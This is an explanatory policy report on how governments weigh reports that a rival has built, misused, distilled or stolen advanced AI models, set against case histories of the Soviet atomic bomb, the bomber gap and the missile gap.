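# How governments respond to reports that a rival has obtained or stolen advanced AI models

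## What it means for a rival to obtain an advanced AI model

On 12 June 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to keep foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Citing one unnamed person, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos.

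A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Such models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and have military and intelligence uses, so a report that a rival state has obtained one puts officials under pressure to act, often before anyone can check it. "Obtained" can mean at least four things. The rival may have built an equally capable model, used someone else's model without permission, or trained its own model on the answers of someone else's, which is called distillation. Or it may have a copy of the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone with enough computing power run the model. News reports easily switch between these meanings. Albergotti's article goes from suspected access to Mythos to the possibility that China might copy it by distillation within a few lines.

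### The rival built an equal model

The claim that a rival built the model itself matters most if true, because that state also has the engineers, data, chips and methods to build the next one. It may still lack the computing power to run the model for many users or to keep up afterwards. According to 80,000 Hours' late 2026 article *China's AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, while the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power. A March 2026 estimate in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* put the average lag since 2023 at about seven months.

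Outsiders can test a model once its maker releases it. If the model is kept secret, they have little evidence beyond purchases of chips and electricity and what the people working on it say. Even good test scores show what a model can do but almost nothing about how its makers developed it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the reported training cost of about $6 million alarmed Washington. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the figure left out DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

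The opposite mistake is to attribute all of a rival's progress to theft. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that Chinese AI scientists are innovative and that a policy assuming otherwise would be mistaken. In a mixed case, a rival builds its own model with stolen know-how. Such know-how is very hard to trace, because a valuable training method may fit into a few sentences that an employee can remember and take to a new job.

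### The rival used the model without permission

Here the model stays on the developer's machines. The intruder sends it requests and receives answers, as a customer would, and can use its abilities for as long as the access lasts. With Mythos, the worry was its skill at finding exploitable flaws in computer code. The intruder cannot alter the model, learn how its developer trained it, or keep using it after the developer closes the account. But the intruder keeps the answers, and a list of software flaws stays useful until somebody repairs them.

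A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. It does not show foreign access, since a paying domestic customer can find one too. The June 2026 order mixed jailbreaking with foreign access, because the only reason a presidential adviser publicly gave for it was a jailbreak of Fable 5.

This should be the easiest of the four claims to check, at least for the developer, which has records of accounts, payments, network addresses and requests. Those records do not always show who is behind an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes commercial services that resell access to Claude in places where the company does not offer it. One of them ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its suspicious traffic with unrelated requests.

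### The rival distilled the model

To distil a model, a developer writes a large number of prompts aimed at one skill, such as coding, collects the stronger model's answers, and trains a weaker model on them. The developer can also have the stronger model write out its reasoning step by step or grade the weaker model's attempts. Companies routinely distil their own models, and Google makes its lighter Gemini Flash models this way. The American complaint is about foreign competitors that do it through false accounts and against the terms of service.

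Distillation gives the copier training data, which saves time. Toner told the senators that it cannot capture a whole model but can let a developer shorten or skip some phases of its own work. The copier still needs a model to train, chips to train it on and engineers who know how to use the data. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, conceded in an April 2026 memorandum quoted by Asia Times that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". They may also lack the original's safeguards.

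How much distillation helps Chinese firms is disputed. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on it. According to CyberScoop, the agencies took the scale of the copying as a sign that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI. Toner had judged it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese firms keep up. Both could be right, because the scale of the copying reflects how hard the firms tried, and outsiders cannot readily measure how much they benefited. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any one Chinese developer.

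The new model keeps the skills it copied but doesn't gain the original's later improvements, so the copier has to copy again to keep up. When Anthropic released a new model, the Chinese firm MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Campaigns of this size are conspicuous. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges by three firms through about 24,000 accounts, with repetitive prompts and, in DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. A copier that instead buys other people's conversations with a model would be much harder to spot, as Martindale (2026) also noted in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

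### The rival holds the weights

Weight theft means copying a model's weights without permission, through intrusion, an insider or physical access. RAND, an American research organisation, called the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work in its 2024 study of how to protect them. The weights of a leading model probably take up several terabytes. The developer cannot switch off a stolen copy, and the thief can run and modify it without the expert team, the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into the original.

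A rival can obtain an open-weight model without stealing it, because the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Most leading Chinese firms have released their best models this way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen weights would carry risks similar to those of open-weight models, possibly with none of the mitigations, because a thief could strip the safeguards from a more capable model and would have no reputation or customers to protect.

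The thief still has to pay for the computing power that the model uses each time it runs. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if developers get more of a model's ability from computation at the time of use and less from training, running costs will far exceed the training costs that the thief avoided. The thief also lacks the methods used to build the model, as well as every later version of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish between using one particular frontier model, which the weights allow at once, and being able to build such models, which comes from the methods. The distinction is a little blurred, because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

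Stolen weights also lose value as training gets cheaper. Ord estimated that the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls by about a factor of four each year. At that rate, a theft that saves $100 million on the first day is worth $25 million a year later and about $6 million after two years. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, gives a much graver estimate, that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That is hard to reconcile with a lag of six or seven months, but it would make sense if the lead had grown or if the thief used the stolen model to speed up its own research.

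Copying several terabytes out of a company's network may set off an alarm. If it doesn't, the developer may see no later sign of the theft, because the thief runs the model on its own machines and the developer receives no record of its use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. Either no theft had succeeded, or any that had may have gone unnoticed or unannounced.

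### How a report reaches a government

Reports of copying and misuse have so far usually come from the affected company. The company has first-hand evidence, and Anthropic claimed "high confidence" when it attributed each campaign to a particular Chinese firm. But outsiders cannot inspect the logs, and the company has its own interests. Anthropic, for example, supports chip export controls and presented its findings as an argument for them.

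Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages and use human sources. Intercepted messages are good evidence of what the rival's own people believe, because the senders do not expect outsiders to read them. But the senders may be boasting or misinformed, and an intercept is usually a fragment. A human source can supply the context and answer follow-up questions, but may invent things, exaggerate or work for the rival. Governments rarely publish either kind of material, so the public can hardly assess it.

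A published benchmark, or score on a standard test, is the most open evidence because others can repeat the test if the model is available. It helps show whether a rival has an equal model, but little else. A press report is only as reliable as the reporter's source, who may have heard the story third-hand.

Confidence also differs within a single report. Attribution, or judging who carried out an intrusion, theft or copying campaign, takes more inference than establishing that it happened, and judging who ordered it takes still more. In the September 2026 advisory, for example, the agencies accused six Chinese companies outright but called the Chinese government's awareness only "likely". Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists the six companies.

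### Possible responses, and their cost if the report is false

A government can verify and wait, tighten security, restrict access or exports, punish the rival, speed up its own programme, sabotage the rival's, or negotiate. Which of these can work depends on which claim is true. Closing accounts hampers misuse and distillation but does nothing about weights the rival already has. Limits on chip sales hinder both a rival that copies a model and one that steals it, since both need computing power. Better security at home does not affect a rival that built the model itself.

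Waiting does the least harm if the report is false, and the most if it is true and the rival is moving fast. A bill that a U.S. House committee advanced in April 2026 would give the executive branch 180 days to determine who had extracted capabilities from American models. Chinese models trail American ones by only slightly longer than that, so the findings on any one model might arrive when China was about to catch up anyway.

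Tighter security is still somewhat useful after a false alarm because it also protects against other thieves. The highest levels of protection require sealed facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and could slow development, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Stricter monitoring of customers will also flag innocent ones.

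When a government restricts access or exports, it burdens its own companies and their customers, whether or not the rival did anything. Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone after the June 2026 order, and that the Commerce Department lifted the controls within three weeks without having explained them.

The United States can punish a foreign company by putting it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, or by freezing its property. Blacklisting requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company acts against American interests, so a mistaken report could be enough. Just Security recommends both measures but warns that they could disrupt firms that rely on Chinese AI, and that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. If the accusation is wrong, the government takes these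 risks for no benefit and its next accusation is less credible.

A state that speeds up its own AI programme because of a false report spends money and may cut short its testing. A rival that sees this has a reason to speed up too, and could end up with the advanced model it was wrongly reported to have. Under a presidential memorandum of June 2026, the US armed forces and intelligence agencies already have orders to adopt advanced AI faster and to guard models against theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

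Sabotage, by cyberattack or by force, is the worst response if the report is false. The government would have attacked a state that had not obtained the model, with no way to undo the attack and a risk of retaliation. Negotiation is less risky. In April 2026 the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message about distillation, and the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the charge, according to Eadicicco's *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*. A false charge would damage such talks, and even if the charge is true, the government may find it hard to press without revealing how it knows.

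### How the kinds of evidence differ in strength

Case histories from nuclear weapons and other technology races are the best source on whether a report was true, because archives have opened and historians can compare what leaders believed with what the rival had. But there are few such cases, and stealing a model means copying a file, whereas a bomb programme needs rare materials and large plants. Statistical studies cover more cases and can show what usually followed, but states do not steal or attack at random, so cause and effect are hard to separate. A mathematical model shows what follows from its assumptions about how rivals behave, but real governments may not fit those assumptions. In exercises, people make actual choices under pressure, but few people take part and they have nothing at stake. The AI episodes of 2025 and 2026 involve the right technology and real decisions, but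 much of the record is secret or comes from interested parties, and nobody outside government can yet tell whether several of the reports were true.

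## Case history: the German and Soviet atomic bombs

Between 1939 and 1950, American and Soviet leaders made several of their biggest decisions about nuclear weapons because of what they believed a rival was building or had stolen. Enough of the archives are now open to compare those beliefs with the facts.

### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. Physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would turn it into a bomb, and in August 1939 one of them, Leo Szilard, got Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt. The letter contained little hard evidence except that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The rest was inference, but it was sensible, since Germany had the discoverers of fission and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best theoretical physicists.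 In 1942 the US Army took over the American research and turned it into the Manhattan Project, an all-out effort to build the bomb first.

In the same year, German officials decided against building a bomb because they thought it would come too late to affect the war. They left Heisenberg and his colleagues with a modest programme of reactor research. The Americans could not confirm this from outside. In late 1943, at the urging of General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the Army set up the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies to look for German nuclear work. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that a leading German physicist had left behind and concluded that Germany had no bomb and could not build one soon. In April 1945 the team found Heisenberg's last reactor in a cave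 at Haigerloch, in southern Germany. It had never sustained a chain reaction, which the Americans had managed in December 1942. The CIA historian Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, still described Heisenberg as on the verge of a bomb when he was captured, but the state of his reactor rules this out.

The discovery changed very little. The fear of a German bomb had lasted five years before anyone could check it, and by that time the project had other reasons to continue. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the project's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because Germany had given up trying to build a bomb, but historians know of no other scientist who resigned for that reason. Szilard, whose warning had helped start the project, organised a petition in July 1945 against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms, but it did not succeed. By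 then the project had cost nearly $2 billion and was about to succeed, and the United States was still at war with Japan. The Army tested the first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

### What Stalin knew, and when he acted

Soviet spies reported on British bomb research in the autumn of 1941. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist working for the British, began passing documents to Moscow that year. Stalin approved a small project under the physicist Igor Kurchatov in the winter of 1942–43. Fuchs moved to Los Alamos with a British delegation in 1944, and in June 1945 he gave his courier a description of the plutonium bomb the Americans were about to test. When President Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin at the Potsdam conference that July, Stalin had known about the American project for years.

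Kurchatov had few resources during the war, which took most of what the country had. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, also suspected that some of the stolen papers were planted to mislead. Four years of excellent intelligence had therefore led only to a small research effort. The bombing of Hiroshima prompted the Soviet government to order an enormous crash programme two weeks later, on 20 August 1945.

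Soviet scientists also learned from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, which they could not be sure of from documents. Steury called this an "incalculable advantage". The American government added to that advantage the same August by publishing an official technical history of the project.

Historians' estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet Union are fairly modest. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified papers for the National Security Archive in Washington, put it at "a year or two", citing David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. Nobody can test this figure, because it compares the real programme with a hypothetical one without spying, but it is consistent with what the stolen papers provided. Kurchatov got a working design from them, and according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the first Soviet device was identical to the Nagasaki bomb. But he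 still needed uranium and factories. Some Soviet ore contained as little as 1 or 2 percent uranium, while the best ore under American control contained 50 percent or more. Kurchatov's team had planned to finish in two and a half years, but trouble with the reactor that made their plutonium delayed them by another eighteen months.

### The forecast

The CIA first estimated in October 1946 that the Soviet Union might produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Over the next three years, as Steury showed, its forecast became more precise but less accurate. In July 1948 the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent Truman *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which called mid-1950 "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable date. The CIA repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. It gave 1953 again on 20 September, three weeks after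 the test, because the analysts responsible had so little contact with their colleagues in scientific intelligence.

Groves and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, did no better. In 1947 both thought the Soviets were still a decade away from a bomb, according to *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996). British intelligence came closest, with a forecast of January 1951.

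The analysts had two main reasons for expecting the Soviet bomb to take a long time. They assumed that the Soviets would need about as long for each step as the Americans had, which didn't account for stolen designs. They also believed that the Soviets would run short of uranium. Britain and the United States had bought up the good ore abroad and restricted exports of the equipment for processing it, and pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little ore of its own.

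The analysts already had good evidence that the Soviet Union had more uranium ore than they estimated. A chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure was useful only for extracting uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons was enough to produce up to 60 tons of metal. Shipping papers showed some of it going to a known uranium plant. The analysts reasoned that a programme of that size would need more ore than they believed the Soviet Union had, and did not raise their estimate.

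American analysts were misled just as much by a lack of evidence. In July 1949 Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, explained the reasoning behind the latest interagency estimate. The analysts had definite proof that the Soviets were making heavy water, which can be used in one kind of reactor, and a reactor of that kind could not yield enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. They had "not even low grade rumors" of the pure graphite needed for the other kind. Arneson would not rule out a graphite reactor, and the Soviets had in fact built one.

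If espionage saved the Soviets one or two years, it explains at most about half of the CIA's error of nearly four years. Without it, the Soviets might have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951, still well before the date the CIA thought most likely.

### Detection, doubt and announcement

The United States was able to detect the Soviet test because Lewis Strauss had asked in 1947 whether anyone was watching for one. Strauss was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the American nuclear programme. The Air Force then set up a detection system, which according to Burr was in routine operation only by the spring of 1949.

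On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska came back with a radioactive filter paper. It was the system's 112th alert. The first 111 had natural causes, and this one barely passed the threshold. The Air Force sent up special flights to collect more samples. Before they had finished, another routine mission picked up a sample twenty times as radioactive as the first, according to *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan. By the early hours of 7 September a laboratory had found fission products, so the source was either a bomb or a reactor accident. Two days later Hillenkoetter gave Truman a first warning. He listed an atomic explosion in Asia as a possible source, along with a volcano in Japan, gas from the American plutonium works at Hanford and an accident at a Soviet plant, according to Lynch (2019) in *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia’s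 First Nuclear Test*.

That evening the radioactive air was moving out over the Atlantic. Carroll Wilson, the commission's general manager, had minutes to decide whether to alert the British. Telling them might break the law on atomic secrets, but waiting would lose the chance for them to collect samples. He telephoned their representative, and British aircraft began collecting the next day. Meanwhile, the US Navy found debris in rainwater at Kodiak in Alaska and in Washington, and Los Alamos independently analysed some of the Air Force's material.

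William Webster, who handled atomic matters at the Defense Department, had foreseen that even strong evidence might not convince everyone, because specialists would have to interpret it and some officials would not want to accept their conclusion. He proposed a panel of outside scientists under Vannevar Bush, the organiser of American wartime research, whom both the military and the commission trusted. Some officials did doubt the finding, chiefly Webster's own superior, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson. When Webster told him that 95 percent of the experts accepted that a test had taken place, Johnson sided with the other 5 percent.

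The panel met on 19 September and questioned the scientists who had collected and measured the samples. Hundreds of samples from across the northern hemisphere agreed in composition and age, which pointed to one large explosion. The panel found them consistent with an atomic bomb that exploded on 29 August. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, told Truman this the next day and asked him to tell the public before the news leaked, since about 300 people already knew. Truman was still not certain that the Russians had the bomb. He had other reasons to wait. Britain had just devalued the pound, strikes were threatening at home, and the United Nations General Assembly was meeting in New York.

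Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949, after reviewing the evidence with the Joint Chiefs of Staff. His statement referred to an "atomic explosion" and avoided the word "bomb", which Hewlett and Duncan thought may have reflected his doubts. He added that scientists had always expected the American monopoly to end, and repeated his call for international control of atomic energy. Members of the congressional committee on atomic energy asked why the country had had no warning, and a few talked vaguely of military reprisals.

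The announcement probably stunned Stalin too, according to Burr. Stalin had not known that the Americans could detect a test, and he had wanted to keep the Soviet test secret to avoid giving them a reason to speed up their own programme.

### The hydrogen bomb: the test or the theft?

The Americans did speed up their bomb programme. On 5 October, according to Time's *The Atom*, Strauss urged the commission to make an all-out effort on the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, though nobody yet knew whether it would work. An ordinary atomic bomb would heat heavy hydrogen until its atoms fused. Adding more hydrogen would make the explosion larger, with no obvious upper limit.

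The commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer. On 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) supported producing more uranium and plutonium and developing better battlefield atomic weapons, but no member would endorse a high-priority programme for the Super. They gave it a better than even chance of success within five years. Six of the eight members present said the United States should never build it, because its only distinctive use was to destroy whole cities and it might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that if the Soviets used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with the atomic bombs it already had. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite all countries to pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without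 inspectors, because a test would probably be detectable from a distance.

The five commissioners split over the Super. In a memorandum to Truman, Lilienthal and two others advised against it, while Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first and go ahead if that failed (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). Dean argued that renouncing the Super would hand the Soviets a possible monopoly. The commission as a whole believed that the Russians knew the basic ideas and could probably build it about as fast as the Americans. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that November, Strauss answered the moral objection by pointing out that the atomic bomb had also been a weapon of unprecedented mass destruction when scientists first proposed it. The Joint Chiefs were sure the Soviets would not hesitate, and warned that holding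 back would look like weakness.

On 31 January 1950, Truman ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. According to a well-known account, he asked his advisers only whether the Russians could build one, and went ahead when they said yes.

Fuchs signed a written confession in London on 27 January, four days before Truman's decision. The police arrested him on 2 February, and the newspapers had the story the next day. In *The H-Bomb*, Hirsch and Mathews (1990) left open whether the confession affected the decision. The confession can hardly have been the main cause, because Strauss had made his proposal nearly four months before, the advisers and commissioners had debated it in October and November, and none of the arguments they sent to Truman depended on a spy. The Soviet test had started the debate, as the commission wrote in the opening lines of its memorandum.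 The Communist victory in China's civil war was another shock that autumn.

The theft had more influence on Truman's second order. On 10 March he approved preparations to produce hydrogen bomb materials in quantity, which turned a research project into an industrial one. Hirsch and Mathews concluded that the Fuchs case "definitely influenced" this order. Fuchs had attended a secret conference on the Super at Los Alamos in 1946, so officials had to assume that the Soviets knew whatever the Americans had known that year.

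The Americans' ideas about the Super at that time were wrong. Within months of Truman's January decision, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues had shown that it would need far more tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, than its designers had assumed. A reactor that made one kilogram of tritium could instead have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Even with the tritium, the reaction would probably die out. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, wrote in a secret history in 1952 that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information "must have led to the same failure". The design that worked came from a new idea in 1951, long after Fuchs had left. Russian documents released since 1990 show that in 1948 Fuchs also passed on a scheme that used radiation to compress the fuel. This qualifies Bethe's verdict a little,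 because the scheme was close to the later solution, but Soviet physicists do not seem to have seen its importance. The report of theft was therefore true, but the officials who hurried because of it had misjudged the value of what Fuchs had passed on.

Fuchs's spying also turned some Americans against their allies. On 13 March Johnson proposed that the United States buy South African uranium alone rather than jointly with Britain and Canada. Secretary of State Dean Acheson and the commissioners objected, and Johnson gave way in April. Despite the Fuchs case, the CIA's nuclear analysts maintained as late as July 1950 that spying on the Manhattan Project had not helped the Soviets.

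The broader review of American strategy was more a response to the Soviet test than to the theft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, the National Security Council had commissioned an assessment of American commitments and military power on 5 January, three weeks before Fuchs confessed. On 31 January Truman ordered a re-examination of national policy in the light of the Soviet Union's "probable fission bomb capability and possible thermonuclear bomb capability". The resulting report, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), went to Truman in April and called for a huge increase in military spending. He did not adopt it until September, after North Korea had invaded the South. In Burr's account, having the bomb made Stalin more willing to back that invasion.

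### What carries over to AI

Most of the certainty in 1949 came from debris that the wind carried out of the Soviet Union. The Air Force, the Navy, Los Alamos and the British could each measure it without relying on an informant or on one another. Because such debris could be measured from abroad, Fermi and Rabi could propose a pledge without inspectors. A thief who copies a model's weights and runs them privately leaves no similar evidence for other countries to measure. A panel like Bush's could still review a report of theft, but it might have only the developer's own logs and a few intercepted messages. Its position would be closer to that of the Americans in 1942, who could not check on Heisenberg until their army reached Germany.

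When a rival releases a model, outsiders can test it and learn from it, much as they could with fallout from nuclear tests. According to Hirsch and Mathews, British scientists learned the key to the hydrogen bomb by analysing debris from a 1955 Soviet test.

Espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, but that figure is a poor guide to how much time stolen model weights would save. More than four years passed between Fuchs's delivery of the plutonium design and the Soviet test, because Kurchatov's engineers had to find uranium ore and build reactors. A thief who already has suitable chips can use stolen weights almost at once. The Soviet figure is a better guide to the time saved by stealing training methods, which the thief's engineers must also put into practice with their own equipment.

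The CIA's mistake about uranium could easily recur with chips. In both cases the United States restricts something a rival needs, then estimates the rival's progress partly from the shortage. The uranium shortage did handicap the Soviets, but the CIA wrongly treated it as a firm limit and discounted the Bitterfeld shipments because they didn't fit. Analysts shouldn't discount reports of smuggled chips, or of training methods that need fewer chips, just because they conflict with an assumed limit.

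A theft of model weights would in one respect be easier to assess than Fuchs's theft of the hydrogen bomb design. In March 1950 nobody in Washington knew whether that design worked, because Los Alamos had not finished the calculations. An AI developer that knows which model a thief copied can test the original to find out what the thief can now do.

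## Case history: the bomber gap, the missile gap and Japan's computer project

The Soviet atomic bomb came years before American analysts expected it. Over the next decade they twice forecast hundreds of Soviet weapons that never appeared, first long-range bombers and then missiles. In the 1980s Western governments also overestimated a Japanese computer project and started several large research programmes to compete with it.

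### The bomber gap

On 13 July 1955, American air attachés at a Moscow air display counted 28 Bisons, new jet bombers that seemed able to reach the United States. Air Force intelligence assumed the Soviets had built about twice as many as they flew. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviets had apparently flown the same ten aircraft past the stand in different formations. In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan cautioned that nobody had confirmed this.

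The display seemed to support a calculation that the Air Force was already making. Its analysts had learned the floor space of the Moscow Bison plant from wartime German aerial photographs. They worked out how many bombers it could produce if it ran two shifts and became more efficient as quickly as American factories did. Then they added the output of a second plant, which the Soviets had not built. The total was about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American planners had also calculated that the Soviets would need about 500 to destroy the targets they supposedly meant to attack, so the two figures appeared to confirm each other.

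In March 1956 the US intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bison bombers and 35 Bears, a propeller-driven type, and would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. They added that they could not say so "with confidence".

Economists at the CIA found the error by studying the numbers on the bombers' tails. The Air Force assumed that the plant made Bisons in batches of ten. But photographs showed numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, and none in between. Other markings gave the dates of manufacture, which showed that the plant had no time to build the missing aircraft. The plant was therefore making batches of five, and the forecast was about twice what it should have been. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small.

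In July 1956 the U-2, a new high-altitude spy plane, photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases, and the photographs showed no Bisons at any of them. The agencies cut their forecasts sharply over the next two years, as a White House aide showed in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The Soviets never had more than 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 used as tankers, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

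The alarm had forced the administration to speed up B-52 production, according to Weapons and Warfare. The U-2 photographs helped the White House refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s, but did not lead it to cancel those already on order. Boeing kept building the bombers until 1962 and delivered nearly 750.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Garthoff pointed out that earlier American forecasts, which put the first Soviet missiles in service in 1960 or 1961, had been nearly right. After Sputnik the agencies brought that date forward to 1958 or 1959. In December 1957 they forecast up to 500 missiles by mid-1961, in Kaplan's view without solid evidence. He concluded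 that the Air Force had kept the old figure of 500 and changed "bombers" to "missiles".

| Date of estimate | Forecast | Later known Soviet number |
|---|---|---|
| March 1956 | 700 heavy bombers by mid-1959 | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| 1957 | 400–600 heavy bombers and tankers by 1960 | As above |
| 1958 | 100–200 heavy bombers and tankers by 1960 | As above |
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles by mid-1961 | 4 |
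| February 1960 | 140–200 missiles by mid-1961, 350–450 by mid-1963 | 4 and 91 |
| August 1960 (CIA's figures) | 150 by mid-1961, 400 by mid-1963 | 4 and 91 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 by mid-1961, 150–300 by mid-1963 | 4 and 91 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 at the time, 75–125 by mid-1963 | 4 (mid-1961) and 91 |

From 1960, the figures are for missiles on launchers, ready to fire. Most of these figures, and the numbers that became known later, come from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a CIA history. The CIA's own forecast of 150 is in its *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

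The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of intercontinental missiles, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact that June. But the Soviets had decided, probably in about 1958, to deploy only a handful of their first model, the SS-6, and wait for a smaller one. The SS-6 weighed about 500,000 pounds, and its super-cold fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. The Soviets kept testing it, however, so the analysts reasonably expected them to deploy it widely.

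Other evidence suggested a small programme, but only because analysts had looked for signs of a larger one and not found them. By August 1958 they had detected only six Soviet tests of intercontinental missiles, followed by a long pause. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the Soviets had run into technical trouble, while the Air Force thought they had finished testing and were already deploying. A panel of outside experts expected 20 to 30 more tests by July 1959. When it met again in August 1959, it had counted 15 and concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace.

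Early in 1960 a working group checked about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the known test range. CIA analysts calculated that a programme as large as the forecasts implied might need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them. The Air Force answered that U-2s had not yet photographed much of the country. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. This theory was almost impossible to disprove, because its supporters could treat a photograph showing no missiles as proof of good concealment.

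The forecasts also matched the interests of the services that made them. A large Soviet missile force justified a larger American Air Force, which competed with the Army and Navy for money. In August 1960 the Air Force forecast 700 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy forecast 200. The lower figure was still too high but much closer to the actual number. Few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took it seriously, partly because it obviously served the Army's and Navy's interests and partly because the Navy's intelligence chief had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb.

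Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that built the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was missing Soviet missile tests. Symington, who wanted to run for president, took the charge to the CIA's director and then to President Eisenhower. An official inquiry found no evidence for it. Lanphier's sources had probably also counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

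Even analysts with no budget to defend tended to give high estimates. According to Garthoff, they reasoned that underestimating the threat might lead to the country's defeat, while overestimating it would only leave the country over-insured.

As with Soviet uranium, analysts had estimated the number of weapons from the resources they thought the Soviets had, but this time the estimate was too high. An estimate of a rival's AI programme based on its stock of chips could also be too high if the rival has decided to use the chips for something else.

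### How satellites settled the question

U-2 flights showed that there was no bomber gap but could not settle whether there was a missile gap. Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, because the Soviets were protesting and he hoped for an arms agreement. On 1 May 1960, Soviet air defences shot down a U-2 on its way to Plesetsk and Yur'ya, two suspected missile complexes in the north, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. Parkinson and Potter thought the mission would have identified the launchers at those sites.

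That August an American satellite called Corona returned its first film of the Soviet Union. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, but the mission covered more ground than all 24 U-2 flights. In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who had offered to spy for the West, told British and American officers that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev had almost no missiles. Penkovsky might have been mistaken or part of a deception, but his account agreed with the satellite photographs, which that summer showed two missile complexes and ruled out many suspected sites.

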